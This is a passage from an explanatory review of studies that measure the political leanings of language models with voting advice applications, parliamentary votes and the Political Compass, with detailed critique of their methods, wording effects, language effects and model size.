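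The method was tested by leaving out one party at a time, fitting the weights to the others and predicting the missing party's ratings. The predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variance in the ratings. This is good evidence that the method can place a party that wasn't used to fit the weights, but weaker evidence that it can place a language model, because parties vote as disciplined blocs and a model's answers may not be as consistent.

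The models were small or old for a paper from January 2026. Six of them, including Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, have between seven and nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, one model specialised for Norwegian and one for Spanish.

### Placements in three parliaments

In the Netherlands, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on left-right. Chen and colleagues call this centre-left and compare it with the social-liberal D66 and the green and social democratic alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. On GAL-TAN, the models scored about 5 to 6, while those two parties scored around 1 to 2. This placed the models closer to the Christian democratic CDA and to ChristenUnie, a small Christian party. Chen and colleagues describe their results as liberal-progressive in all three countries, but their Dutch map doesn't fit that description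 or the label "left-libertarian".

The Norwegian placements were further left and closer to GAL, near Labour, the Socialist Left, the Red party and the Greens. In Spain, the models formed a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the social democratic PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts.

The paper also reports how often each model voted the same way as each party. In the Dutch figures, the parties' left-right positions do not explain the pattern of GPT-4o mini's agreement with them.

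| Dutch party | Profile | In the 2022–2024 coalition | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party | left-wing | no | 77.1% |
| GroenLinks–PvdA | green and social democratic | no | 76.0% |
| BBB | agrarian populist | no | 68.7% |
| PVV | far right | no | 54.6% |
| ChristenUnie | Christian | yes | 52.0% |
| D66 | social-liberal | yes | 50.9% |
| CDA | Christian democratic | yes | 45.0% |
| VVD | conservative liberal | yes | 41.1% |

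In the paper's figures, GPT-4o mini agreed least with the VVD, the prime minister's party, and more often with the PVV than with D66, although the text names the far-right PVV and FvD as the parties with the lowest agreement. All four coalition parties are near the bottom. Opposition parties usually support more motions than the coalition does, so a model that votes "for" most of the time will resemble the opposition, whatever the motions propose. This could also explain the Dutch GAL-TAN scores, since the opposition included both strongly GAL and strongly TAN parties.

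In Norway, GPT-4o mini agreed with the Red party on 72.0% of votes, the Greens on 69.8% and the Socialist Left on 63.7%, but with Labour on only 34.8% and the Conservatives on 23.6%. The first three parties were in opposition throughout the period, while Labour and the Conservatives each led the government for part of it, so a left lean can't be fully separated from a tendency to support opposition proposals. Not every model leaned left. One agreed with the Conservatives on 67.4% of votes and with the Red party on 36.0%.

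The Spanish figures are the least convincing. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B have agreement rates within 0.2 points of each other for each of the ten parties. The most likely reason is that both voted "for" almost every time, in which case each rate is just the share of initiatives that the party supported. Both models agreed most with the PSOE, which has governed since 2018, at about 59%. Two other models agreed most with the far-right VOX, at 44% and 46%. Models that differ mainly in how often they vote "for" would also form a straight line on the map, like the one in Spain.

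Chen and colleagues do not report the score a voter would get by always answering "for". This baseline would be easy to calculate, and without it, it is hard to tell how much of the left lean in these results comes from a tendency to agree with any statement.

### Changing the party name and the prompt

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues told the model which party had proposed the motion. They kept the text the same and named each party in the parliament in turn, so any change in the vote had to come from the name. They report gains and losses of support separately, each on an index from 0 to 100.

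For GPT-3.5 in the Netherlands, attributing the motion to the PVV produced a loss of 52.7 and a gain of 5.6, compared with 1.5 and 39.1 for GroenLinks–PvdA. Losses were generally largest for right-wing and far-right parties, especially with Llama 3 8B and the GPT models. Llama 2 7B differed in that its support in Spain was higher whichever party the prompt named. Motions in the main test carried no party name, so these effects don't enter the map directly, but they suggest that a model asked for its view of "the PVV's proposal" may react to the party as much as to the policy.

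Chen and colleagues also reworded the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail, reversed the order of the two answers, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". The smaller models changed a noticeable fraction of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed any, and the maps stayed nearly the same. They did not reword the motions themselves. A model that votes "for" on almost everything can also pass this check easily, and they note that models with a strong tendency towards one answer gave that answer more consistently.

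### Why models end up near the middle

A party's position at the edge of a map depends on consistent voting. Suppose two blocs always vote against each other, and experts rate one at 1 on GAL-TAN and the other at 9. If every motion has the same weight, a model that sides with the GAL bloc 75% of the time gets

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.

A model that splits its votes evenly gets 5. It may have voted at random, or it may have taken the GAL side on every motion about minority rights and the TAN side on every motion about policing. A moderate party could also score 5, and the map would show all three at the same point.

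In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this kind of offsetting when they tested 43 models on American politics. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. To gauge consistency, they measured how evenly the models' votes on bills in Congress were divided between the two parties' majority positions. The median for models corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, while the median member of Congress voted with their own party about 95% of the time. On Supreme Court cases, the models' split was close to even. They think the models' votes are mixed because the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is the conservative one.

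The same models' positions also changed with the comparison group. On a map based on 1,221 votes by 1,327 members of Congress, most were between the two parties on the main axis. Aldahoul and colleagues then used PCA to place the models among 60,000 American survey respondents, based on 46 policy questions, and every model came out on the Democratic side. They fitted the models and respondents together, but about 40 models among 60,000 people have almost no influence on the axis. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the Congress map and among the most liberal on the voter scale, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. The questions, the roles in the prompts and the comparison groups all differed, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them.

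Some models end up outside the range of the people or parties used to draw the map. On the scale for Supreme Court justices, a few models scored as more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson, who is at the liberal end of the court. A regression will give a coordinate for any set of answers, including combinations that no party has ever held, but the leave-one-out check is weak evidence that such a coordinate is right. Researchers could report how much of each model's answers the map captures, as with the 14% figure for ChatGPT.

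One half of a label such as "left-libertarian" can have stronger evidence than the other. ChatGPT's left-right position in Germany is fairly secure, but the libertarian part depends on an axis that puts the SPD next to the AfD. Chen and colleagues' Dutch models score near the middle on both scales, and "centre-left" describes at most one of them. Giving both coordinates alongside those of the nearest parties avoids the problem.

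## Testing whether wording, language or model size decides the result

A model's placement can depend on details that would hardly matter to a person, such as which answer the prompt lists first. To check this, researchers change one detail at a time and compare the answers. The table illustrates the usual tests with Wahl-O-Mat's statement on air traffic.

| Test | Example | What a consistent model does |
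|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | the same prompt 30 times | mostly gives one answer |
| Paraphrase | "Flights should carry a higher tax" | gives the same answer |
| Negation | "Air traffic should not be taxed higher" | switches sides |
| Opposite meaning | "Air traffic should be taxed less" | usually switches sides |
| Swapped labels | "disagree or agree?" instead of "agree or disagree?" | gives the same answer |
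| Different instruction | "Is this beneficial or harmful?" | gives the same answer |
| Translation | the German original | gives the same answer |

Negating a statement exposes yes-saying, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. It is a stricter test than replacing the statement with its opposite, because someone who wants to keep the tax on flights as it is can consistently reject both a higher and a lower tax.

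### 239 statements in six versions

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) ran all of these tests except translation on one dataset, ProbVAA. They collected 239 statements from VAAs for parliamentary elections in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote a negation and an opposite. Including the original, each statement has six versions, for a total of 1,434 sentences. The models received the sentences in English translation.

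Ceron and colleagues put each sentence into 12 prompts, combining six instructions with two orders of the answer labels. This gave 17,208 prompts for each model. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, or more than half a million per model. They used only one of the instructions to ask whether the model agrees. In the other five, they asked whether the statement is more likely to be "beneficial" or "harmful", or "favorable" or "detrimental", which is a slightly different question.

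The reliability test uses the share of positive answers among the 30 given to each prompt. To estimate how much that share might vary by chance, it draws 1,000 new sets of 30 from those answers, with replacement. An answer counts as reliable only if the resulting 95% interval is entirely above 0.55 or entirely below 0.45. This requires at least 22 of the 30 answers to be on the same side, so a split of 20 to 10 counts as no clear answer.

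A statement passed every test under a given instruction if the model's answer was reliable, stayed the same across the paraphrases and when the answer labels were swapped, and reversed when the statement was negated or replaced with its opposite. Ceron and colleagues used only these statements to work out a model's political leaning. The answers to them are unlikely to result from word order or a preference for the word "agree".

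The study tested Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements, along with one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of each.

### How the models compared with the students

The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of matching answers for matches that would occur by chance:

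κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of pairs in which both versions got the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For paraphrases, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For negations and opposites, the answers should differ, so the best possible score is −1.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
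| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 35.9% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 74.8% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but far less consistent on negations. For a respondent who agrees with half of the statements, the students' correlation of −0.69 between answers to statements and their negations means switching sides on about 85% of the negations, compared with 68% for the model's −0.36. Llama 2 13B did as well as the 70B model on negations. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on negations and opposites.

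The students may have been closer to perfect consistency than their kappa of −0.69 suggests. Kappa can reach −1 only if a respondent agrees with exactly half of the statements. Someone who agrees with 70% of them and reverses their answer to every negated version gets −0.72. The models' scores have the same limitation, so the gap between them and the students is hard to convert into a number of contradictions.

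### Left on welfare, right on law and order

Ceron and colleagues used the Chapel Hill ratings to sort most of the parties into left, centre and right. They then simulated a respondent that agrees with every statement. Its answers matched left and centre parties more often than right-wing ones, so a tendency to agree could by itself make a model look left-wing.

They therefore analysed the reliable agreements and disagreements separately. The disagreements are the harder test, because right-wing parties reject more of the statements and a model that answers "no" at random will tend to match them. But every model's disagreements were closest to the left-wing parties. Llama 2 70B's disagreements matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones, which a tendency to answer "yes" can't explain.

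The study distinguishes a political bias, a preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which also requires the preferences to fit together. To look for a worldview, three annotators assigned the statements to eight policy issues from Smartvote's scheme. For example, supporting an hourly minimum wage counts as support for an expanded welfare state, and opposing it counts as support for a liberal economic policy.

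The medium and large models clearly supported an expanded welfare state and a liberal society. They also supported environmental protection, though Llama 2 13B and 70B did so only moderately. These positions fit a left-wing party. But Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 also favoured law and order, and the medium and large models moderately favoured a liberal economy and restraint in public spending. They had no clear position on migration, which divides European parties more sharply than most issues.

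Support for law and order belongs to the TAN side of the second dimension and fits poorly with the "libertarian" half of "left-libertarian". But this finding rests on few statements. Only 19 concern law and order and 16 concern restrictive migration policy, and unreliable answers reduce these numbers further. An issue score near zero can mean that a model's answers were balanced or that too few of them were reliable. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview, and that a left lean can be reliably claimed only for models with at least 20 billion parameters.

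### Newer models on the same statements

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the ProbVAA statements to four newer open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Besides negations and opposites, they used four kinds of rewrite that change the grammar but keep the meaning. For example, in a statement about whether event organisers "should be able to request" a vaccination certificate, the quoted words became "should be able to make a request for". Others used the passive voice or moved part of the sentence to the front.

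The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, again 30 times per prompt. An answer counted as a clear lean if its 95% interval lay outside a narrow band around neutral. A pair counted as a flip if both versions got a clear lean but the answers contradicted each other.

| Model | Answers with a clear lean | Flip rate, depending on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | nearly all | 3.5% to 27.0% |
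| Gemma 3 12B | slightly over half | 0% to 19.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% to 68.2% | 0% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.2% to 56.2% | 0% to 14.3% |

Negations and opposites caused more flips than the grammatical rewrites, so these models still have the old weakness. The larger model in each family flipped less often but also gave fewer clear answers. The flip rate leaves out pairs with an unclear answer, so a model can lower it just by moving closer to neutral.

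Huang and colleagues also compared the effect of wording with that of the subject. Changing a statement's grammar while keeping its meaning typically moved Gemma 3 12B's average answer by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. Switching to a different statement moved it by 1.6 to 1.8 points, and repeating the same prompt moved it by about 0.3. Changing the grammar therefore had roughly a third to a half of the effect of changing the subject.

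To find where in the model a rewrite takes effect, they saved the internal values from a run with the original statement and copied them, one layer at a time, into a run with the reworded one. Copying the output of the middle and late layers restored the original answer most reliably, and much the same layers worked for every kind of rewrite they could test. This shows where the changed answer can be undone, which isn't necessarily where the change began.

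The largest of these four models has 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind the main commercial chatbots.

### Whether models tend to say yes

The failures on negation look like yes-saying, but direct evidence for a general habit of agreeing is weak. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on short legal texts in English, German and Polish. The models first chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered the same question in yes/no form, for example "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" A model that tends to agree should choose "valid" more often in the yes/no form.

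In English, the opposite happened. GPT-4o chose the first label for 2,129 of 3,394 texts, but said "yes" only 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed with that label. When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", it said "no" only 1,476 times, although answers consistent with its earlier choices would have included 2,129. Braun describes a bias towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, but GPT-4o said "yes" to this second question more often than its earlier choices imply. All five models endorsed the first label less often in both forms than they had originally chosen it. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

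These questions were about contracts and definitions, and a model may behave differently when judging a policy. The results are still a good reason to measure yes-saying on the questionnaire itself, with negated statements, instead of assuming it.

### Instructions, answer order and labelled scales

In the "spinning arrow" experiments, different opening questions moved models to different places on the Political Compass. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of ten prompts from that study with the effect of generation settings, using four open models with between four and eight billion parameters. Temperature made no significant difference to any model's score, and only one other setting did, for one model. Prompt wording significantly changed the economic scores. Researchers can therefore put less effort into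 settings and more into varying the instructions.

Kamal and colleagues also trained each model further on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. This changed the Compass scores, but whether the text was political made no consistent difference. On the economic axis, Llama 3 8B's score moved significantly after three of the neutral datasets and two of the political ones. Reading summaries of scientific papers would not normally change a person's politics, so the training may have changed how the models use the answer scale. That would shift a score without changing what the models would write about politics. The study did not test this.

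The largest experiment of this kind is *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which put the Compass to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in 300 combinations of language, instruction, context and answer format. The paper also rebuilt the website's secret scoring rule from 372 sets of random answers, which made it possible to calculate how bad answering habits affect the score. For example, a model that always picks the first option will "strongly disagree" with every proposition when the options are in the usual order, which puts it 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. The experiment therefore included versions that reversed the order of the options, the order of the letters or numbers attached to them, or both. Averaged over all the versions, this habit gives a score of zero.

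One of the instructions told the models to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where the models first wrote a free answer, this instruction raised their agreement with a proposition on racial superiority by 1.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and with a proposition on astrology by 1.20 points. The models had become more willing to agree with whatever proposition they were given, rather than more racist or more interested in astrology, but the Compass records this as a political change.

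A very small clarification can matter just as much. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models imitate real adults from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policy proposals. The prompt described each person, including their position on a numerical left-right scale. In one experiment with Qwen3 32B, the researchers added only a note that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right".

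This clarification changed 28.1% of the choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil. It also changed which proposals divided the simulated left from the simulated right. In Chile, the correlation between these divisions and those among real people went from −0.44 to +0.41. The model had apparently applied the scale partly backwards before the clarification. But the share of choices that matched the real person's rose by only three to four points on average, and swapping the order of the two proposals still changed at least a quarter of the choices.

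The experiment used simulated voters, so it does not show where Qwen3 itself stands. A chatbot asked to place itself or a party on a scale from 0 to 10 may also answer differently depending on whether the prompt explains the numbers.

### German, English and twelve other languages

Rettenberger and colleagues gave five open models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election, in German and English. To get one-word answers, they added "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's turn, so that the models would treat it as the start of their own reply. Llama 3 70B's results were almost the same in both languages. It matched the Greens at 88.2% in German and 86.8% in English, and the AfD at 21.1% and 17.1%. Most of the smaller models' results changed more. Llama 3 8B, for example, matched the SPD at 63.2% in German and 72.4% in English.

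Exler and colleagues repeated the test on seven open models with the 2025 edition. The table shows the gap between each model's score with the Left and its score with the AfD, and which of the five parties now in parliament is nearest to the model.

| Model | Gap, German | Gap, English | Nearest party, German | Nearest party, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9 points | 4 points | SPD | SPD |
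| Llama 2 7B | 14 points | 22 points | Left | Left |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 points | 25 points | SPD | Left |
| Simplescaling S1 32B | 28 points | 38 points | Greens | Greens |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33 points | 22 points | Greens | Greens and SPD |
| Llama 2 70B | 38 points | 46 points | Left | Greens |
| Llama 3 70B | 51 points | 54 points | Left | Left |

Translation changed the nearest party for two models and produced a tie for a third. The gap grew in English for four models and shrank for the other three, so English did not consistently make the models more left-wing, although the study's average moved slightly in that direction.

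Language also had an inconsistent effect on how often the models answered neutrally. In 2024 they gave more neutral answers in English, but in 2025 they gave about seven more in German on average. The prompts may partly explain this. The 2025 English prompt included "Never explain yourself!", which is missing from the German version in the paper's appendix. A fair test of language needs instructions that match as closely as the statements do.

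*Navigating the digital spectrum* covers 14 languages, which makes it easier to see whether English and German are unusual. The choice of language typically moved a model's Compass coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Without a role, Gemma 3 12B had an average economic score of −2.73, so such a shift would leave it on the left. Languages with less text on the web did not behave differently as a group, and Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did. When the models played political roles, the roles kept roughly the same positions relative to each other in every language, so the models do not seem to adopt a country's politics when prompted in its language.

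### Whether larger models are further left

Exler and colleagues turned each model's agreement scores into seats in an imaginary parliament and calculated the average position of the seats:

θ = Σ(position × seats) / Σ(seats).

*Large Means Left* assigns positions to the parties by their seating order in the Bundestag, with −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Larger models were further left on average. Those with seven or eight billion parameters were 9% left of the centre, those with 32 billion 14%, and those with 70 billion 22%.

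The scale is odd because the Greens sit at zero, so a model that agreed only with them would count as centrist. More importantly, θ also depends on how decisively a model answers. A model that is always neutral has similar scores with every party and lands near zero. Mistral 7B had the smallest θ and looks more moderate than Llama 3 70B because it was neutral on all but three of the English statements.

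Neutral answers don't fully explain the difference, though. Neither Llama 3 model gave any in English, yet the gap between the Left and the AfD was 25 points for the 8B model and 54 for the 70B model. The smaller model may have more moderate views, or its answers may contain more noise. The agreement scores don't show which, because a model that gave Llama 3 70B's answers to slightly under half of the statements and answered the rest at random would also have a gap of 25 points on average.

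*Navigating the digital spectrum* measured the share of each model's most likely answers that pointed in the left or libertarian direction. A model whose answers didn't depend on the propositions would score 50%.

| Model | Economic propositions | Social propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55% | 55% |
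| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 69% |

Gemma 3 1B scores near the centre of the Compass because its answers cancel each other out, not because they are moderate. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" almost 80% of the time. When it was given a political role, its answers pointed in the assigned direction only half the time, whatever the role was.

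The larger models were much better at playing roles, including right-wing ones. As an authoritarian right-winger, Gemma 3 27B answered in the assigned direction on 77% of the economic propositions and 81% of the social ones, compared with 50% and 53% for the 4B model. Size probably mainly helps a model apply any position consistently, including the left-leaning one it takes by default. If size simply pushed models to the left, the larger ones should be worse at right-wing roles. The authoritarian left was an exception. In that role, even Gemma 3 27B moved in the authoritarian direction on only 53% of the social propositions, so something other than ability must hold the models back.

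*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' reactions to politicians' social media posts with several prompts and found that, in most model families, larger versions were no more consistent than smaller ones. The paper suggests that the models that could be run locally may all have been too small to show an effect of size. Some of the disagreement between prompts arose because models reacted to a side issue in a post or said they lacked context, which does not necessarily mean their political position had changed.

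### Results that hold up under rewording

For larger models, the general direction is the most secure result. In all 14 tests by Exler and colleagues, the Left, the SPD and the Greens scored higher than the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the AfD. This was true even of the smallest models, but for Mistral 7B in English the differences were only a few points, and a handful of different answers would have erased them. The six runs by Hartmann and colleagues show the same general direction.

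The order of the top parties is much less certain. Averaged over the seven models in the 2025 test, the Left, the Greens and the SPD were within 1.3 points of each other in German. In the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, the average distances from ChatGPT's texts to the Social Democrats and to the liberal Centre Party differed by less than 0.001 on a scale four points wide. Moving the result for one of the 97 statements by one point could change either distance by about 0.01, ten times the difference between them. A small rewording could therefore change which party a headline says a chatbot "would vote for".

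A model's answer to a single statement is even weaker evidence, unless the model gives the same answer to a paraphrase and the opposite answer to a negation. A researcher who wants to report that a chatbot supports a tax on flights can test both in a few minutes. For a small model, it makes sense to run these tests on the whole questionnaire before calculating any party scores.

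## What the tests have found from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Merel van den Broek, a master's student at Leiden University, had ChatGPT fill in StemWijzer for a machine learning course. Van den Broek chose the 2021 edition because ChatGPT was trained on texts written up to that year. According to Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application*, ChatGPT came closest to the Socialist Party, Denk (which appeals mainly to voters with a migration background) and D66. It was furthest from JA21, BBB and Forum voor Democratie (FVD), all on the right. Van den Broek called the result almost a perfect ranking from left to right. A second questionnaire, the Political Orientation Test, also gave a left-liberal result.

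Hartmann and colleagues used the same StemWijzer edition as van den Broek at about the same time. In both tests, ChatGPT was closest to parties left of centre, but the nearest party differed. GroenLinks came first in Hartmann's test but was not in van den Broek's top three.

### 418 statements from eleven elections

Thirty statements are too few to separate neighbouring parties. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) used 418 statements in *GermanPartiesQA*, from the Wahl-O-Mat editions for ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. In May 2024 they put each statement to six commercial models ten times, in German. The models had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and the researchers recorded refusals and balanced replies as neutral. They applied the Wahl-O-Mat formula without weights.

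| Model | Greens | SPD | Left | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.5% | 61.6% | 58.8% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 63.4% | 61.5% | 59.4% | 53.6% | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Command R+ | 65.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 56.4% | 41.3% |
| Command | 59.0% | 62.3% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 44.3% |

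The same three parties lead for all six models, and the AfD is always last. The two Command models, from the Canadian company Cohere, are closest to the SPD, and the other four are closest to the Greens. The scores hardly changed between runs, with standard deviations below 1.4 points. The number of statements affects precision more. If the answers vary as much from statement to statement as ChatGPT's did on the 2021 statements, the standard error of a score falls from 5.5 points with 38 statements to about 1.7 with 418. The true error with 418 is probably somewhat higher because similar statements come up in several states.

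Batzner and colleagues conclude that the more powerful OpenAI and Cohere models lean further left than their predecessors. GPT-4o fits this conclusion, as it scored 8 to 10 points higher than GPT-3.5 with each of the left parties and lower with the other three. Some of that change could come from fewer refusals, however, because the researchers coded refusals as neutral. Command R+ fits the conclusion less well. It agreed more than Command did with every party except the AfD, including the FDP (up 5.2 points) and the CDU/CSU (up 3.1), so it moved away from the AfD rather than simply to the left.

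### Telling the model who is asking

Batzner and colleagues then repeated the questionnaire, adding a politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education to the prompt. One version of the prompt began "I am" and the other "You are". They expected "I am" to shift the answers partway towards the politician's party, and "You are" to replace the model's usual answers altogether. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for the leaders of the six parliamentary groups.

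| Politician | Score with own party, no identity given | "I am" | "You are" | Nearest party after "I am" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolf Mützenich, SPD | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% | Greens |
| Friedrich Merz, CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% | CDU/CSU |
| Katharina Dröge, Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% | Greens |
| Christian Dürr, FDP | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% | FDP |
| Alice Weidel, AfD | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% | FDP |
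| Dietmar Bartsch, Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% | Greens |

Both versions moved the model towards the politician's party by roughly 5 to 13 points, and neither had a consistently larger effect. Even when answering as Alice Weidel, GPT-3.5 agreed more with the FDP and the CDU/CSU than with the AfD. It either had learned too little about the AfD's positions or kept part of its usual answers.

Batzner and colleagues prefer to call the "I am" results personalisation rather than sycophancy, because the test can't show that the model was trying to please anyone. The prompt is also ambiguous, since a model given "I am Friedrich Merz" and then a questionnaire may fill it in on his behalf. A test that includes no information about the user shows the answers a stranger would get. Someone who has told the chatbot about their politics may get answers several points closer to their own party.

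### Three tests of the 2025 federal election

The Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election went online on 6 February. Within five days, the Stuttgart chamber of commerce had put the tool's statements to ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek and the French Mistral. Table.Media's *Wahl-O-Mat* (2025) describes the answers as surprisingly similar. DeepSeek favoured abolishing the EU's special tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which would benefit Chinese manufacturers, but one answer is weak evidence of national bias.

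Dormuth and colleagues ran each of three models five times in the days before the election. They asked whether the model had a "neutral, favorable or unfavorable view" of each statement. ChatGPT sometimes answered only after they told it to behave like a human. They also had the models choose which statements should count double, as Wahl-O-Mat users can.

| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1, distilled | Average |
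|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 79.6% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% |
| SPD | 75.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Left | 80.7% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| BSW | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| CDU/CSU | 47.5% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 47.4% |
| FDP | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 45.3% |
| AfD | 26.9% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 28.2% |

This study is the source of the often-repeated summary that chatbots agree with left parties more than 75% of the time and with right-wing parties about 30% of the time. Its text gives the AfD average as 33%, but the three AfD scores average 28.2%. The 75% figure also excludes the BSW, which is economically left.

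GPT-4o is nearest to the Left, DeepSeek V3 to the SPD and the distilled R1 to the Greens. The distilled R1 is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so it is weak evidence about how Chinese models differ from American ones. The double weights also make the scores harder to compare with other tests, because a model's score can change even when its answers don't.

Kurtulus and Kruspe put the same 38 statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 3 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI. They tested Grok only in English and the other two in both German and English. Their English scores look much lower than those of Dormuth and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.58 with both the Greens and the Left, 0.55 with the SPD, 0.34 with the FDP, 0.26 with the CDU/CSU and 0.11 with the AfD. DeepSeek's highest score was 0.42, with the SPD.

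The main reason is that Kurtulus and Kruspe counted only identical answers as matches, as StemWijzer does, and treated refusals as mismatches. The models chose "neutral" more often than the parties did, which lowered their scores.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the scores. With 38 statements, a score of 0.58 means 22 matches with the Greens, and 0.11 means four with the AfD. ChatGPT therefore matched neither party on at least 12 statements, most likely because it answered "neutral". If it was neutral on exactly 12 and both parties took a side on all of them, Wahl-O-Mat's half points would raise the Greens' score to 74% and the AfD's to 26%. Those figures are close to what Dormuth and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

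In German, ChatGPT's scores rose with every party, to 0.84 with the Greens, 0.45 with the CDU/CSU and 0.26 with the AfD. A change of opinion is unlikely to explain this, because moving towards the Greens on a disputed statement usually means moving away from the AfD. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest that German wording anchors the models in the domestic debate. Fewer neutral answers would also raise the scores with every party, and seem a simpler explanation. Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the left lean as largely independent of language, which is true of the order of the parties but not of the size of the scores.

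GPT-3.5 appears in three of the German tests, in slightly different versions, which makes it possible to see how much the method matters.

| Test | Wahl-O-Mat edition | Greens | AfD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, main run | federal, 2021 | 72.4% | 38.2% | 34 points |
| Batzner and colleagues | eleven editions, 2021–2023 | 63.5% | 43.3% | 20 points |
| Kurtulus and Kruspe, English | federal, 2025 | 57.9% | 10.5% | 47 points |
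| Kurtulus and Kruspe, German | federal, 2025 | 84.2% | 26.3% | 58 points |

The gap between the Greens' and the AfD's scores nearly triples from one test to another. Much of this difference probably comes from how often the model took a side and how the researchers scored it when it did not. Comparing a 2023 score with a 2026 score therefore can't show whether chatbots have moved left, unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

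### Nineteen models in Saxony-Anhalt

In 2024, data journalists at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper, had ChatGPT answer the Wahl-O-Mat for the state elections in Thuringia and Saxony. Brussels Signal's *German State elections experiment suggests AI has leftist bias* (2024) summarises the result as support for vegan food, opposition to deportations and a preference for socialist parties.

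The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) published a much larger test in late August 2026, before Saxony-Anhalt's state election on 6 September. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reports that the test covered 19 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers. The FAZ gave each model the 38 statements six times in the same wording and scored the answers with the official formula.

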